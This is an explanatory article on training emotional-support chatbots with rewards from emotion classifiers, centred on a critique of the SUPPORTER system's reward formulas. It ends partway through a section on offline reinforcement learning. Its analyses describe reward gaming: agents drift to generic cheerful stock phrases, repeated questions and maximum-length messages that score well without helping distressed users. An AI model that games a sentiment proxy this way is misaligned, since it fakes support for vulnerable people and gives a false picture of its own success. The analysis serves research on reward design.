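# Rewarding emotional-support agents when a classifier finds positive emotion in the user's reply

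## What is an emotion-classifier reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by giving each reply it writes a score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. An emotion-classifier reward comes from a second model, an emotion classifier, which takes a text and outputs a probability for each of several emotions. Researchers have tried such rewards on agents that talk with people in distress. The more positive emotion the classifier finds, ideally in what the person writes back, the higher the agent's reward. The aim is relief, a reduction in the person's distress, whether or not it shows in their wording. The classifier can detect only expressed affect, the emotion a text appears to convey, so training optimises expressed affect as a proxy, a measurable substitute for relief.

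### The emotional support task

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined the task that much of this research uses. One person, the seeker, comes to the conversation with a negative emotion, rated from 1 to 5 for intensity, and an underlying problem. The supporter, who is another person or an agent, knows none of this beforehand and has to find out what is wrong, comfort the seeker and then suggest something that might help. The conversation counts as effective if the emotion is less intense at the end, whatever words the seeker uses.

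Liu and colleagues built a dataset called ESConv to give models examples to learn from. Paid online workers took both roles, seeker and supporter. The seekers talked about their own problems, most often ongoing depression, a job crisis or a breakup, and about three quarters of the conversations concerned something they were going through at the time. Supporters had to pass a tutorial on exploring, comforting and suggesting, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. The supporters were peers, not counsellors, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) warns against treating ESConv as a stand-in for crisis counselling. The original paper reports 1,053 conversations and 31,410 messages, but *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports 1,300 conversations. ESConv has become a standard resource, with 330 citations by June 2025 according to *Before and After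 ChatGPT* (2026).

ESConv also includes ratings by the seekers. After every two messages from the supporter, the seeker rated their helpfulness from one to five stars, and just over half of those ratings were fives. Seekers also rated the intensity of their emotion before and after the chat, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14. That is a big drop, but conversations were selected partly for it, since the filter normally required an improvement of at least one point. Liu and colleagues also corrected some intensity ratings by hand where seekers seemed to have read the scale in reverse. ESConv is best understood as a collection of chats that went well, and it has no comparison group to show how much the support contributed.

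An emotion-classifier reward ignores all of these ratings and works from the text alone.

### From a sentence to a number

One classifier turns up repeatedly in this work. Jochen Hartmann released it in 2022, and its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, lists seven outputs: anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness and surprise. Inside, a small pretrained language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts these into one raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$. A standard formula then makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one:

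$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the sentence "I love this!", the model gives joy a probability of 0.977, surprise 0.009, neutral 0.006, anger 0.004, sadness and disgust about 0.002 each, and fear 0.0004. The joy probability can serve as a positive-affect score, a single measure of positive emotion.

Joy is the only clearly positive category on the list, so there is little else to use as the reward. The classifier must label gratitude, hope and calm either as joy or as something else. A seeker who writes "I suppose I could ring her tomorrow" may have made real progress, but the classifier might well label the sentence neutral.

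The model's training data also matters. One of the six training sets comes from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), for which people labeled 58,000 Reddit comments by hand. At least three raters read each comment, without seeing its author or forum, and marked the emotions they thought the writer was expressing. They could not know how the writer felt. One comment that ends "Thank you so much!" was labeled gratitude and approval. Other training texts come from Twitter, television dialogue and students' reports of their own emotions, so the labels do not all mean quite the same thing.

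Hartmann used 2,811 examples per category and held back a fifth of them for testing. The model classified 66% of the test examples correctly, against 14% for random guessing. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, quote the same 66% when they use the model as a reward for their support agent, SUPPORTER. The figure covers all seven categories on text such as tweets and Reddit comments, so it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong about joy in support conversations, which is the error rate a reward would depend on.

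### How the score changes the agent

In reinforcement learning the agent is a policy: a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ a probability, given the conversation so far, $x$. A language model builds that probability up one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The reward is the positive-affect score of some text $u$, and training looks for weights that make its average as high as possible:

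$$r=p_{\text{joy}}(u),\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r\,]$$

The difficulty is that no formula connects the weights directly to a person's reaction. A policy gradient gets around this by trial and error. The policy writes a reply, the score comes in, and the weights move according to

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes the reply more likely. The bracket sets how far to move the weights, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline $b$ is roughly the score expected at that point in the conversation, so training makes a reply more likely if it scores above $b$ and less likely if it scores below.

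Left to itself, this procedure can drift towards any text that scores well, sensible or not. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's reply probabilities move away from those of the starting model $\rho$. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the penalised reward as

$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

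where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

One of their experiments closely resembles the emotion reward. The model continued excerpts from books, and a classifier trained to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones supplied the reward. They explain that without the penalty, the model would produce incoherent text. The classifier was a fairly poor substitute for human judgement, even for something as simple as upbeat prose. They trained another version on 5,000 human judgements of which continuation was the most positive, and human evaluators preferred it to the classifier-trained version 77% to 23%.

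*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty, by keeping the policy near its starting point, limits the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy. It also notes that some recent training of reasoning models drops the penalty. However, one of its examples used rule-based rewards, and no such rule exists for whether a person feels better.

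Here is an example with invented numbers. A seeker writes that she has failed an exam and dreads telling her parents. The policy replies that this sounds frightening and asks what she expects them to say. She answers that she feels a bit calmer after saying it aloud, and the classifier scores joy at 0.60. If the baseline is 0.40, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy's reply is now twice as likely under the policy as under the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, and the reward is 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53. This is 0.13 above the baseline, so the update makes the policy's reply somewhat more likely.

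But she might have answered the same question by writing that her father will be furious and she cannot stop crying. The joy score might then be 0.02, and the update would make the agent less likely to ask that question. Yet supporters in ESConv usually begin with questions like this, and an honest answer may well be bleak.

### Which text the classifier reads

In the example, a real person answered the agent, but this is rarely practical in training. Each of Ziegler and colleagues' runs used two million sampled texts, and nobody can show distressed people that many replies from a half-trained agent. Researchers therefore give the classifier one of five substitutes for a real person's reply.

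| Text the classifier reads | Where it comes from | Does it depend on the agent's new reply? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reply | The policy | It is that reply |
| A recorded reply | A user turn stored in a dataset, written in answer to whatever came before it in the original conversation | No |
| A predicted reply | A model's estimate of the sentiment of a turn that does not exist yet | Yes, as far as the model has learned the connection |
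| A simulated reply | A language model playing the seeker | Yes |
| A live reply | A person talking with the agent | Yes |

Scoring the agent's own reply takes the fewest resources and is the easiest reward to satisfy. The policy controls every word of the reply, so it can raise the score by writing cheerfully, regardless of the effect on the seeker.

Recorded replies have the attraction that real people wrote them, but there is a catch, which a line of algebra brings out. Suppose the reward were simply the joy score of the recorded reply $u$. That score is the same for every reply the policy might write, so the average update is

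$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p_{\text{joy}}(u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p_{\text{joy}}(u)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The policy would learn nothing. A recorded reply becomes useful only once the designer ties it to the new reply in some way, as Zhou and colleagues do by comparing the two scores. Whatever the policy learns after that comes from the comparison the designer picked, since the person in the dataset never saw the new reply.

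Another way to use recorded replies is to train a second model on them. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) started from 3.1 million messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta. They ran Hartmann's classifier on the user's next turn and marked the bot's message as good if the classifier labelled that turn as joy and it had at least five words. They then used these labels to train a model to predict the sentiment of the user's next turn. Their system wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This isn't reinforcement learning, because the chatbot's weights never change, but the same predictor could serve as a reward. That reward would be subject to the predictor's errors as well as the classifier's.

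A simulated user is a language model that plays the seeker and responds to what the agent actually said. For instance, *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) turns ESConv into an interactive test with avoidant, passive and negative seeker personas, and uses another language model to judge success. Such a seeker may or may not react as a person would, and that has to be tested separately.

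Only live replies come from someone whose distress the agent could relieve. Pang and colleagues used data from live conversations, but they left giving users the improved model and collecting their new reactions for future work. Even when a reply is live, the classifier's only input is its wording.

### Where the idea came from

Early attempts to elicit a chosen emotion from the other person used no reward. In *Predicting and Eliciting Addressee's Emotion in Online Dialogue*, Hasegawa, Kaji and colleagues (2013) collected about 311 million exchanges from Japanese Twitter and labeled a post with an emotion if it contained an expression such as "glad" or "lonely". They assumed that the message just before it had caused the emotion. If someone replied to a get-well wish with thanks and said they were happy to hear it, the wish was labeled as a cause of joy. Nobody checked whether the thanks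 were sincere or merely polite, and later systems that score the user's next turn make the same assumption.

Hasegawa and colleagues used these pairs to train a separate reply generator for each of eight emotions, borrowing methods from machine translation. Two judges assessed the generated replies to 396 messages. Both judged that the reply would elicit the intended emotion in 92 cases, compared with 74 for a generator without the emotional tuning. The gain is modest and depends on the judges' guesses about how a recipient would feel.

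Lubis, Sakti and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Eliciting Positive Emotion through Affect-Sensitive Dialogue Response Generation* (2018). In their *Affect-sensitive Dialogue Response Generation for Positive Emotion Elicitation*, human judges compared pairs of replies and chose the one with the more positive emotional impact, and the network learned to imitate the chosen replies. Later, for *Dialogue Model and Response Generation for Emotion Improvement Elicitation* (2019), 30 volunteers watched upsetting videos and discussed them with a professional counsellor. The volunteers then replayed the recording and moved a cursor to show how they had felt at each moment. The group chose self-reports to capture what participants felt, including emotions they had not shown.

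Zhou and colleagues place SUPPORTER in this line of work, which they extend from single replies to whole conversations. The move to reinforcement learning also gives the model more freedom than imitating approved replies, which keeps it close to things people have said. A model trained on a reward can settle on anything that scores well, within the limits set by any penalty used in training.

These rewards are easy to confuse with rewards for sounding empathetic. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents EmpRL, which rewards empathy in the agent's own reply. Its classifiers read that reply in context and give it a grade of none, weak or strong for reacting with feeling, for showing an understanding of the situation, and for asking about it. They also grade the reply that a human listener gave at the same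 point. The reward is highest when the two sets of grades match, so the agent loses reward for showing more empathy than the human did as well as for showing less. EmpRL uses a policy gradient method and a KL penalty, much like the systems described above, but its reward does not depend on what the user writes next.

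## What does the positive-emotion reward on ESConv measure?

SUPPORTER is the main attempt to train an agent on ESConv by rewarding it for eliciting positive emotion. No seeker replies to the agent during training, so Zhou and colleagues built the reward from the agent's new reply, the seeker's earlier messages, and the seeker's next message in the original conversation. The emotion part of the reward therefore measures how positive the agent sounds and how closely its tone matches something the seeker wrote to the original human supporter.

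### How SUPPORTER chooses a reply

SUPPORTER starts from a small, 90-million-parameter BlenderBot model, as specified on the project's code page, *Code for Supporter* by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023). An encoder converts the conversation so far into lists of numbers, and eight small networks, called "experts", each transform those numbers for a different prediction task. Four experts predict the positive and negative emotions in the seeker's latest and next messages. The other four predict positive and negative keywords in the supporter's reply and in the seeker's next message.

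The emotion labels were generated automatically. COMET, a model that generates commonsense inferences, produced ten likely emotional reactions for each message, and a dictionary of word ratings was used to sort them into positive and negative. For the keywords, Zhou and colleagues built a graph of 2,433 words, linking those that tend to appear in neighbouring messages. In their example, the word "close", from a seeker whose school has closed, is linked to "understand" on the positive side and "frustrated" on the negative side.

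The policy learns which expert to choose through reinforcement learning. After it picks one, BlenderBot's decoder, which writes text, turns that expert's output into a short prompt and adds it to the conversation. This happens twice before the decoder writes the reply. Zhou and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The baseline is a second network's estimate of the total reward, in which rewards from later picks count slightly less.

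The policy chooses among experts, while the decoder learns its wording from a separate loss that makes the human supporter's recorded reply more likely. The training objective has no KL penalty, but this imitation loss probably has some of the same effect, because it pulls the wording towards what people wrote. The model first trains for five passes through the data on imitation and prediction alone, the "warm start", and then for three passes with the rewards switched on.

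### The four rewards

Let $f(u)$ be the positive-affect score that Hartmann's classifier gives a text $u$. The agent is at turn $T$, the seeker's messages so far are $c_1,\dots,c_T$, and $M$ is the maximum number of turns, which Zhou and colleagues set to 10. The conversation-level reward compares the new reply $y$ with everything the seeker has written so far:

$$r_{\text{conv}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{M}\Big)\,\big[f(y)-f(c_t)\big]$$

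The turn-level reward compares the reply with $c_f$, the seeker's next message in the dataset:

$$r_{\text{turn}}=\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{M}\Big)\,\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\big|f(y)-f(c_f)\big|\Big)$$

The other two rewards are for coherence, and they exist because an agent chasing positive emotion might otherwise answer everything with "Come on!". The first checks the reply against the conversation so far, $C$:

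$$r_{\text{context}}=g(C,y)\;e^{\,n_{\text{linked}}/n-1}$$

The factor $g$ is a classifier's probability that the reply belongs to this conversation. Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier to tell real replies from randomly substituted ones, and it was right 85% of the time. In the exponent, $n$ is the number of keywords in the reply and $n_{\text{linked}}$ is the number that the graph connects to keywords in the conversation. The exponential equals 1 if all of them connect and about 0.37 if none do. The fourth reward, $r_{\text{future}}$, has the same form but checks the reply against $c_f$, using a classifier that was right 77% of the time.

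The total is a weighted sum:

$$r=0.1\,r_{\text{conv}}+1.0\,r_{\text{turn}}+0.1\,r_{\text{context}}+1.0\,r_{\text{future}}$$

Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by search, trying only 0.1 and 1.0 for each. Both rewards weighted 1.0 depend on the recorded next message.

### The seeker's feelings drop out of the conversation-level reward

The conversation-level formula looks like a measure of how far the agent has lifted the seeker's mood. Multiplying out the bracket gives a different picture. If $w_t$ stands for the cosine weight at turn $t$ and $S_T$ for the sum of the weights up to turn $T$, then

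$$r_{\text{conv}}=S_T\,f(y)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,f(c_t)$$

The seeker's messages are already fixed when the agent replies, so the second term is the same for every possible reply. Only $f(y)$, the positivity of the agent's own words, can raise the reward. The formula therefore ranks the possible replies from most to least positive, in the same order whether the seeker is in despair or already cheering up.

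Zhou and colleagues say the difference $f(y)-f(c_t)$ should never be negative and should grow over the conversation as the agent moves from empathy to elicitation. But the formula allows negative values. It also never gives a subdued reply the higher reward, even at the first turn, when they want empathy to dominate. The incentive does get stronger, since $S_T$ rises from 0.99 at turn 1 to 4.35 at turn 5 and 5.85 at turn 9. That fits their intention, but it happens because each turn adds another term to the sum, and the shrinking cosine weights slow the growth.

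Later descriptions of SUPPORTER leave this out. *Before and After ChatGPT* presents the reward as ESConv's emotion intensity, which the seekers rated themselves, but none of the four formulas includes those ratings. *ESCA* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists SUPPORTER among systems that use the change in the seeker's emotion as feedback. The formula does include the seeker's earlier scores, but they don't affect which reply is chosen.

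### Matching a message written to someone else

The turn-level reward is supposed to account for the seeker's reaction. It is highest when the agent's reply and the recorded next message have the same positive-affect score. But the seeker was answering a human supporter in that message. If the supporter had just made a useful suggestion and the seeker was delighted, SUPPORTER gets a high reward for sounding delighted too, whether or not its own reply contains anything useful.

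For example, a seeker at turn 3 might have sent messages that score 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10. The agent could give a bright reply that scores 0.6 or a flat one that scores 0.1. The cosine weights for the first three turns are 0.988, 0.951 and 0.891, which add up to 2.83. The seeker's weighted scores add up to 0.158, which is the same for either reply. The bright reply therefore gets a conversation-level reward of 2.83 × 0.6 − 0.158 = 1.54, which becomes 0.154 when multiplied by the reward's weight of 0.1. The flat reply gets 0.013 after the same weighting.

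The turn-level reward depends on the recorded next message. If that message scores 0.10, the bright reply's score differs from it by 0.5, so the reply receives 0.891 × cos(π/4) = 0.630, while the flat reply matches it exactly and receives the full 0.891. If the recorded message scores 0.90, the bright reply's score is much closer to it than the flat reply's. The table shows the sum of the two weighted emotion rewards, excluding the coherence rewards.

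| Score of the recorded next message | Bright reply (0.6) | Flat reply (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.154 + 0.630 = 0.78 | 0.013 + 0.891 = 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 + 0.794 = 0.95 | 0.013 + 0.275 = 0.29 |

The flat reply scores higher than the other reply in the first row and much lower in the second, even though the two replies and everything the seeker has said so far are the same in both rows. The rows differ only in how the seeker responded to a different supporter, not to SUPPORTER. That other supporter may have been tactful or clumsy at that point.

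Over many conversations these accidents partly average out. From the turn-level reward, the policy can learn to guess how positive the seeker's next message was going to be, based on the conversation so far, and to adopt a similar tone. That may be a reasonable habit for a supporter, since it discourages jokes at a bad moment, but it is different from learning to elicit positive emotion.

The formula would be strange even with a live seeker, because its absolute value lowers the reward when the seeker ends up happier than the agent sounded. Suppose a plain question from the agent, scoring 0.1, leads someone to talk a problem through and write back happily, scoring 0.9. The agent elicited positive emotion and should get full marks for that exchange, but its turn-level reward is 0.275 (bottom right of the table).

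### Do the cosine weights work as described?

Zhou and colleagues write that the gap between the reply and the seeker's next message should shrink as the conversation nears its maximum length. The printed weights do the opposite, because the weight on matching is highest at turn 1 and falls to zero by turn 10.

Something close to the intended behaviour does come out once the two emotion rewards are added together. For any turn, setting the derivative of their weighted sum to zero gives the reply score that earns the most, relative to the score of the recorded next message:

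| Turn | Weight on matching | Weight on the agent's own positivity | Best-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.04 above the recorded message |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.13 above |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.26 above |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 above |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.59 | As positive as possible |
| 10 | 0 | 0.59 | As positive as possible |

Scores cannot go above 1, so a very positive recorded message leaves less room above it. Early on, the best policy is to stay close to the seeker's expected tone, and later to be more upbeat than the seeker. This is roughly the shift from empathy to elicitation that Zhou and colleagues wanted, although it happens because the reward for matching fades. From turn 8 onwards, the most positive reply always gets the highest reward, whatever the seeker wrote next.

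It is also unclear how the rewards are weighted after turn 10. ESConv conversations average almost 30 messages, or about 15 exchanges, so many run past this maximum. The angle in the formula then exceeds 90 degrees and its cosine becomes negative. Taken literally, the turn-level formula would reward the agent for failing to match the recorded message, and the conversation-level incentive would shrink until it vanished at turn 19. Zhou and colleagues may have capped the weights or left out the later turns, but they don't say which.

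### What the training changed

Zhou and colleagues used the four reward formulas a second time, as test scores. They compared SUPPORTER with other models and with versions of itself that lacked one component:

| Model | Conversation-level emotion | Turn-level emotion | Coherence with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTER | 0.743 | 0.409 | 0.681 |
| SUPPORTER without emotion rewards | 0.664 | 0.391 | 0.660 |
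| SUPPORTER with experts picked at random | 0.683 | 0.395 | 0.657 |
| SUPPORTER after the warm start only | 0.629 | 0.402 | 0.644 |
| MoEL | 0.658 | 0.390 | 0.391 |
| BlenderBot-Joint | 0.611 | 0.398 | 0.710 |
| Bart-Joint | 0.635 | 0.402 | 0.723 |

MoEL is an earlier model for empathetic conversation. BlenderBot-Joint and Bart-Joint predict a support strategy, such as asking a question, and then write a reply that fits it. None of the three was trained on SUPPORTER's rewards.

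SUPPORTER has the highest score on both emotion measures, and removing the emotion rewards lowers both. The training therefore did what the rewards asked of it. Whether seekers would feel better is a separate matter, because the test uses the same classifier and the same recorded messages as the training. A model that had learned to exploit a quirk of the classifier would look just as good. (The scores aren't percentages of correct predictions either, as *Before and After ChatGPT* describes them.)

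Compared with the warm-start model, full training raised the conversation-level emotion score by 0.114 and the turn-level score by only 0.007, even though the turn-level reward had ten times the weight. The agent learned to sound more positive but hardly got better at matching the seeker's next message. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and a difference of 0.007 could easily be noise.

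Improving on one goal can also mean doing worse on the other. When the policy picked one expert instead of two, the conversation-level score rose to 0.801, but the turn-level score fell to 0.382, below MoEL's. When it picked four, the scores were 0.673 and 0.413, and coherence with the context dropped to 0.594.

SUPPORTER is less coherent than the two strategy-based models, probably because of some difference other than the emotion rewards. Zhou and colleagues find the gap acceptable because they think an agent must give up a little coherence to move a conversation away from negative topics. Their ablation doesn't support this explanation, since removing the emotion rewards lowered coherence from 0.681 to 0.660 when it should have raised it. Coherence was lower still after the warm start, before any training with rewards.

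The gap between the agent's positivity and the seeker's average positivity tended to rise and then fall during a conversation for every model, including those with no emotion reward. After turn 6, SUPPORTER kept a larger gap than the others. The reward may explain the larger gap, but the rise and fall must have another cause.

### Why stock phrases did so well

MoEL's second place on the conversation-level score is the most revealing result in the comparison. It had no reward for positive emotion and by far the lowest coherence of the models in the table, yet it beat both strategy-based models. Zhou and colleagues found that it kept producing generic lines such as "I am glad I could help you". Its vocabulary was correspondingly narrow, with only 2.4% of its words distinct, about half SUPPORTER's figure.

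The classifier scores the seeker's reply without the surrounding conversation, and a word like "glad" is strong evidence of joy. The conversation-level reward then multiplies that score by a positive number at every turn up to the tenth. A stock phrase that works once will therefore work again with another seeker, even in a conversation about something else. The emotion formulas also include no penalty for repetition.

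In one of the published sample conversations, a seeker has lost a job after ten years and has no close family to turn to. MoEL answers, "I think that it is great you have a great job!" Zhou and colleagues don't give the classifier's score for that sentence, but a low score seems unlikely. The turn-level reward would penalise the reply if the seeker's recorded next message was much gloomier, but only for the reply's tone. Only the coherence rewards could penalise it for making no sense, and the one that checks it against the conversation so far has a weight of 0.1.

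SUPPORTER produces similar lines. Later in the same conversation, after the seeker expresses confidence about finding a better job, it writes, "I am glad that I could be of some help to you," which more or less fits. In another sample, a parent who cannot afford Christmas presents says that anything homemade would turn out badly. SUPPORTER acknowledges how hard making things can be, then warmly encourages the parent to be proud of being able to make them, which contradicts what the parent has just said.

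Most of SUPPORTER's sample replies are better than this. For example, it asks the laid-off seeker whether they know anyone in a similar position, a sensible question that probably doesn't score highly for joy.

### What people thought of it

Zhou and colleagues also had three crowdworkers compare pairs of models. The crowdworkers acted as the seeker in 100 distressing situations from the test data, chatted with both models, and chose the better one on several criteria. For supportiveness, they chose the model more likely to change a user's emotions from negative to positive.

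The workers found SUPPORTER more supportive than BlenderBot-Joint in 59% of comparisons and less supportive in 34%, with the rest tied. Against Bart-Joint, the split was 51% to 38%. Both differences were statistically significant. The workers also judged SUPPORTER more coherent than BlenderBot-Joint, by 54% to 32%, the opposite of the automatic result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one incoherent reply matters less over a whole conversation. The automatic coherence score may also miss much of what people notice.

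This is better evidence than the automatic scores because the workers read and answered SUPPORTER's replies. But they were acting out someone else's problem, so they had no distress of their own for the agent to relieve. They were judging what would probably help someone with that problem.

The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem for judging the reward. The workers compared SUPPORTER with the two strategy-based models, a version that had no emotion experts, and a version that picked experts at random. They never compared it with the version that lacked the emotion rewards, which would have shown whether people notice any benefit from them, or with MoEL, which would have shown whether people like stock phrases as much as the formula's scores favor them.

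### Stated limitations and later systems

Zhou and colleagues list three limitations. Reinforcement learning was unstable, the system could draw more on psychological theory such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the reward needs improvement. They write that a reward model would ideally learn from human feedback, and that a larger one would make the policy less likely to overfit to the reward. They limit their claims for SUPPORTER to the everyday support that friends and family might give, and claim no benefit in conversations about self-harm or suicide.

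Later researchers have mostly looked for a different reward. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) object to positive emotion as the target. When they ran another sentiment classifier on seekers' replies, a perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758, while a reply that admitted things would not be easy but showed a real willingness to change scored 0.583. They therefore trained their agent to bring out seekers' values, such as caring for others or making their own choices.

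For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a second agent that kept positive emotion as its goal but took the signal from a simulated seeker who responds to the agent, which removes the problem of the recorded reply. After conversations with simulated seekers, the estimated intensity of negative emotion was 1.75 out of 5 for the values agent and 1.86 for the emotion agent, a difference they do not mark as significant. The estimates came from a language model, and on ESConv they correlated only weakly (0.345) with what human seekers had reported. Politeness could also still affect the test, because a conversation could end as complete once the seeker expressed gratitude and scored at least 0.6 on the same classifier, and that "Thank you" would meet both conditions.

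Other recent systems base the reward on a language model's judgment instead of an emotion classifier. *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) simulates the rest of the conversation after each candidate reply, and a language-model critic decides whether the seeker's problem is resolved. The reward is higher when the problem is resolved in fewer turns. Li and colleagues use a critic that scores each reply 1, 0.5 or 0 based only on how well it carries out the chosen support strategy, so the seeker's mood plays no direct part in the reward.

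*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) evaluates agents on ESConv with a judge that picks one of four outcomes, from "worse" at −1 to "resolved" at 1, and counts "somewhat better" as a success. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) uses a reward model that learns from preferences between replies and rates replies from several perspectives, which comes closest to what Zhou and colleagues had hoped for. None of these systems keeps SUPPORTER's two emotion formulas.

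## What happened when agents were rewarded for predicted or recorded user sentiment?

SUPPORTER's emotion rewards relied on messages that seekers had written to somebody else. Researchers working on general chatbots had already tried to avoid this problem. Some trained a look-ahead predictor to estimate the sentiment of the user's next turn before it was written. Others recorded people's responses to chatbots and credited each response to the bot message that had prompted it. Three projects between 2019 and 2023 tested such signals in open-domain chat, which can be about any topic. None recruited people in distress, so applying their results to support agents requires some inference.

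### Rewarding a predicted reaction

Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *HappyBot* that an empathetic person thinks about how a remark will make the listener feel before making it. To turn this into a reward, they built, in two steps, a model to predict the listener's reaction.

Shin and colleagues first trained a sentiment classifier on film-review sentences and short descriptions of emotional situations. It judged the sentiment of existing sentences correctly about 91% of the time. They ran it on the users' turns in their chat data, treated its output as the correct labels, and trained the look-ahead predictor on them. The predictor takes a user's message and the reply to it, and estimates the sentiment of the user's next message. It was right about 71% of the time.

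The drop from 91% to 71% is expected because people react differently to the same remark. The 71% measures how often the predictor agrees with the classifier, which also makes mistakes. The predictor matches the real tone of the next message in about 67% of cases (0.71 × 0.91 + 0.29 × 0.09) if there are only two labels, the two models' errors are independent, and the classifier is as accurate on chat as on its own test data.

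Even that accuracy may overstate how well the predictor works as a reward. Someone describing a wonderful holiday will probably stay cheerful whatever the chatbot writes, so a predictor can get many cases right from the user's mood alone. The agent can learn only from the part of the prediction that changes with its reply, and overall accuracy doesn't measure how large that part is.

The agent itself was a small recurrent network. Its training loss mixed the policy gradient with imitation of recorded human replies:

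$$L=\lambda L_{\text{reward}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{imitation}}$$

As in SUPPORTER, the imitation term helps to keep the text readable. Shin and colleagues also trained a version with the same mixed loss but a different reward, the classifier's score for the agent's own reply. Three crowdworkers rated each agent's replies in 50 dialogues on scales from 1 to 5:

| Source of the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
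|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation only | 3.013 | 3.173 | 2.967 |
| Agent rewarded for its own positive sentiment | 3.180 | 3.187 | 3.140 |
| Agent rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.327 | 3.593 | 3.327 |
| Human reply in the dataset | 3.651 | 3.752 | 3.718 |

Rewarding the agent's own positive tone produced about half of the gain in empathy but almost none of the gain in relevance. For example, when a user writes about freezing when it was their turn on a roller coaster, the agent trained to sound positive answers that it sounds like a lot of fun, while the look-ahead agent writes, "I bet you were scared." This is the most encouraging result in the paper for support agents, because it suggests that a reply can score well on predicted user sentiment by acknowledging fear.

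It is less clear that looking ahead was responsible. The classifier that scored the agent's tone read only the agent's reply, whereas the predictor also read the user's message, so it could learn that users tend to respond well to replies that fit their messages. A reward based on both texts might have done equally well without predicting anything, but the comparison doesn't include one.

No user ever replied to the trained agent. The crowdworkers judged single replies to conversations that other people had already had, and they found the trained agent's replies more empathetic. The experiment did not test whether users would have reacted as positively as the predictor expected.

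### Learning from reactions people really had

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 exchanges with members of the public and paid workers over several months. They then trained new agents offline, meaning that the agents learned only from these recorded conversations and could not try out new messages on people. They trained the agents this way so that they could check each one before it talked to people, in case it had learned something inappropriate.

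Each reaction in this record belongs to the bot message that caused it, so the data contain real evidence about what follows from what. The difficulty is to value messages that no bot ever sent. Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect if the agent adds the token $a$ to the text so far, $s$. Training moves each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

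where $s'$ is the text after the token has been added, $r$ is any reward received at that point, and $\gamma$, set to 0.5, makes later rewards count for less.

The maximum in this formula tends to select overestimates. Suppose that all 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary are worth 0, and that the network's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be around 0.4, and the formula will pass that error back to earlier tokens as if it were a real reward. An agent that could talk to people would try the overrated token, get no reward, and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't test the token this way.

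The reward combined seven signals, each weighted between 12% and 16%. Two were based on the user's sentiment. One was the sentiment of the user's response, and the other depended on whether the most positive moment in the conversation came later than the most negative one. Jaques and colleagues measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a model trained to predict which emoji appear in tweets. It gives a probability for each of 64 emoji, and they gave each emoji a positive or negative weight and added up the weighted probabilities. The other five signals were the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), similarity in meaning between the user's message and the agent's, and whether the agent had asked a question.

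### From endless questions to constant good cheer

Without a penalty for unusual language, the agent asked a question in every message and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens. Its messages were barely English. One began, "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting," and the agent later repeated it almost word for word.

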